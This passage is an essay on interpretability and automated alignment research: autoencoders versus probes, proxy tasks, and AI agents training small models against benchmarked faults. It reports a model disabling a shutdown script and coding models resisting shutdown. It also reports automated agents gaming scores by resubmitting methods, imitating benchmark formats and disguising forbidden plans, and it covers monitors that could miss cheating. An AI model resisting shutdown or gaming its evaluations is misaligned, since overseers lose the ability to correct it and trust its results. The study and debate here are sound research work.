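| Linear probe | Nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples |
| One direction from the autoencoder | Failed even on the training examples |
| About 20 directions | Good on familiar kinds of example, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on an autoencoder's copy of the activations did worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the originals, apparently because the copy had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

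A small reconstruction error can hide such a loss. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces 95% of the variation in a model's activations, and signs of harmful intent account for 1% of that variation. The autoencoder could lose all of that 1% and still reproduce 95% of the total. Reconstruction error treats all variation alike, so it can't show whether the part a user needs is missing.

One task can't show that a tool is useless, and the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. But other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that combining autoencoders with simpler methods did not consistently beat combining the simpler methods alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results had misled them several times. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a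 strong simple method to compare with. They also warn that reconstruction error may not be a good proxy for the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues reduced their team's basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but they did not stop using them. The autoencoders had revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end of a prompt, which the team then removed. In Nanda's summary, autoencoders are good for finding possible explanations when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but work less well than simpler tools when the concept is already known.

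Improving the reconstruction error was thus partly a diversion. The team could have run its comparison with linear probes earlier, since probes already existed and took less compute. But the team changed course within about a year, without waiting for a more capable system to fail.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts with a North Star, a goal that would directly help people prepare for AGI if achieved. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can carry out on today's models and that gives a clear result. For example, the North Star might be to stop future models from recognising tests, and the proxy task might be to stop one current model from recognising them.

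They judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. By this standard, lower reconstruction error was a bad proxy.

The team knows that researchers can also overfit to a proxy task. A lie detector might recognise only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that lied strategically. Team members are supposed to look for flaws in their own proxies regularly, by asking how the score could rise without progress on the goal and what happens on different data. If the task no longer tracks the North Star, they change it.

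Some alignment researchers have criticised a task they admire, the 2025 attempt to discover a goal that colleagues had planted in a model. Some participants had access to the training data, which included a few suspicious documents, so part of their success came from what was in effect a clever document search. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

Researchers may also start from curiosity, without a proxy task, but then they set a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time is up, researchers try to show that their findings help with some objective task, preferably while talking to someone outside the project. If they can't, they may extend the time once before moving on. The team accepts longer limits for work that takes longer, such as designing new kinds of network.

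It also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one study, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, and the team could have spent months examining the model's activations. Instead they read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.)

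The explanation was specific enough to test. If Gemini had kept disabling the script after the clarification, the team would have had to drop the explanation. Reconstruction error had never provided such a test, because no value of it would have shown that the autoencoders were the wrong approach.

### Does planning crowd out understanding?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected that this kind of planning drives people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo thinks much of a generation of safety researchers has settled for small reductions in risk. He fears that newcomers will give up on a deep understanding of intelligence without knowing that anyone ever sought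 it. But he added that the DeepMind team's approach was more principled than much of the other work he had in mind.

The team had anticipated this kind of objection in its announcement and conceded that its approach might sacrifice some breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, and they want part of the field to continue with it. But they believe interpretability already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also regard the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue, and researchers who still have ideas or signs of progress can do so.

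Both sides are partly guessing how many researchers already work on basic questions, and the team admits it finds this hard to judge. Moving some people to proxy tasks does little harm if most researchers follow their curiosity. But if everyone adopts the new method, nobody will be left to do the slow work that Ngo wants.

Yogesh makes a different criticism in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post. It distinguishes judging interpretability research by whether researchers learned something true about how a model works from judging it by whether they improved a practical result, such as how often they catch deception. Yogesh expects the second standard to take over because it is easier to assess. Research on a model's internals takes more effort than methods that treat the model as a black box, but it now has to beat those methods on practical results. Yogesh therefore expects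 the projects that survive to be those that improved a measured result, whether or not anybody understood more afterwards.

This is Wentworth's selection argument applied to a field he had partly exempted from it. Yogesh's example is a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that trains a model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic warned that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the translation could describe something the activation does not contain. A monitoring team might find the sentences useful without knowing whether they are true.

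The team answers this kind of worry by saying that a proxy task can measure understanding. Someone who believes they know why a model does something can test that explanation by predicting how a particular change will affect the model's behaviour and then making the change, as the shutdown study did. But such a test shows only that the explanation holds for one behaviour of one model. This falls far short of the general account of intelligence that Ngo hopes for, and the team does not claim otherwise.

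By contrast, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which ran the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, explores freely until its members think they know what is going on. They use an objective task mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful, but attributes this partly to good judgment and doubts that most researchers could safely copy this approach.

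### Which alignment research can AI systems do?

The choice between clear scores and hard questions matters more now that AI systems do some of the research. Developers can train an AI researcher, or simply let it try again and again, if they have a way to tell good work from bad. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
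|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear, quantitative score | Making a model cheat less often |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, with some judgment about what they mean | Testing whether AI assistance helps people to find errors in AI work |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Working out how AI could become dangerous, or whether all the evidence together shows that a system is safe |

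Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds, because scientists have a good record of recognising progress in fields with experiments. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about old questions and have no way to check their answers afterwards.

He expects that making a superintelligent system safe will require conceptual work, but thinks people may need less of it to build AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. They could automate the experimental work first and use it to improve their methods for judging conceptual work. He acknowledges that those methods would be difficult to test, because researchers would want to try them on questions whose answers they know, and conceptual questions rarely have agreed answers.

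A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* warned that work on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue and can recover from a failed attempt. In alignment research, they depend on human judgment, which may be wrong, and they may not get a second try.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how automated research could mislead people even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people judge them with systematic biases. Mistakes that fit those biases would go unnoticed. Human researchers make such mistakes too, but AI systems would probably make ones that are harder to spot, partly because their research is optimised more strongly for human approval.

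Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion when they are combined. Suppose three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same dangerous model in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If they all miss the same models, that figure is 10%. Someone who assumes independence in the second case will underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of 100, even though the miss rate measured for each test is correct.

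### An experiment with automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose ten faults with clear scores on existing benchmarks, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power seeking and reward hacking. For each fault, five AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

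An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

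The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares. A method that achieved 80%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of about 43% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). A method that failed to improve any one of its benchmarks scored zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by specialising in an easy benchmark. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its maths or its ability to follow instructions.

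Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents to see whether they had reduced the fault or only raised the score. The leading method improved the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI system held conversations designed to provoke a fault, these methods reduced it in almost all comparisons. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using several different proxies evidently made it harder to raise the scores without changing the behaviour.

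The team also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for their best ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result, whereas people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

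In another comparison, 30 runs began with a human idea and 30 with a direction the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well, so this kind of human guidance did not help.

The agents mostly relied on methods that were already popular. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. They seem to have searched where it was easiest to look, though an AI judge found the human ideas no more original. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual proposals for these two faults, the agents produced more original methods that scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In conversations meant to provoke the faults, the unusual method did much better for power seeking and worse for flattery.

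A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor may have missed some cheating.

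In a separate test, the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, and with only 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, which covers only the ten faults, so the small gap doesn't mean that the two versions were almost equally safe.

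### What "well-characterized" leaves out

The agents could work on these faults because people had already noticed, described and built tests for them. Before July 2026, Anthropic had no test that resembled the conditions in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider, so an automated researcher would have had no score to improve.

Some faults may also appear too slowly to study in this way. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on its own for days, each attempt takes days, and safety may improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks, which a developer might well do.

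They also left out eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice couldn't solve, which they name as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise. They chose benchmarked faults partly because automating work on them is safer. The results therefore don't count against Wentworth, who never doubted that researchers can make progress on problems with visible results. The agents do make such progress much cheaper. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the team paid its human participants $150. Human researchers could use the time they save to work on problems without a score, but funders would have to support them through years with few visible results.

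Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast faults that nobody has described yet. It would receive what developers knew about one generation of models and predict what went wrong with the next. Researchers could check these forecasts against what happened in several past generations. However, the record of past failures would contain only those that somebody noticed, so it would omit any fault that every generation had hidden.
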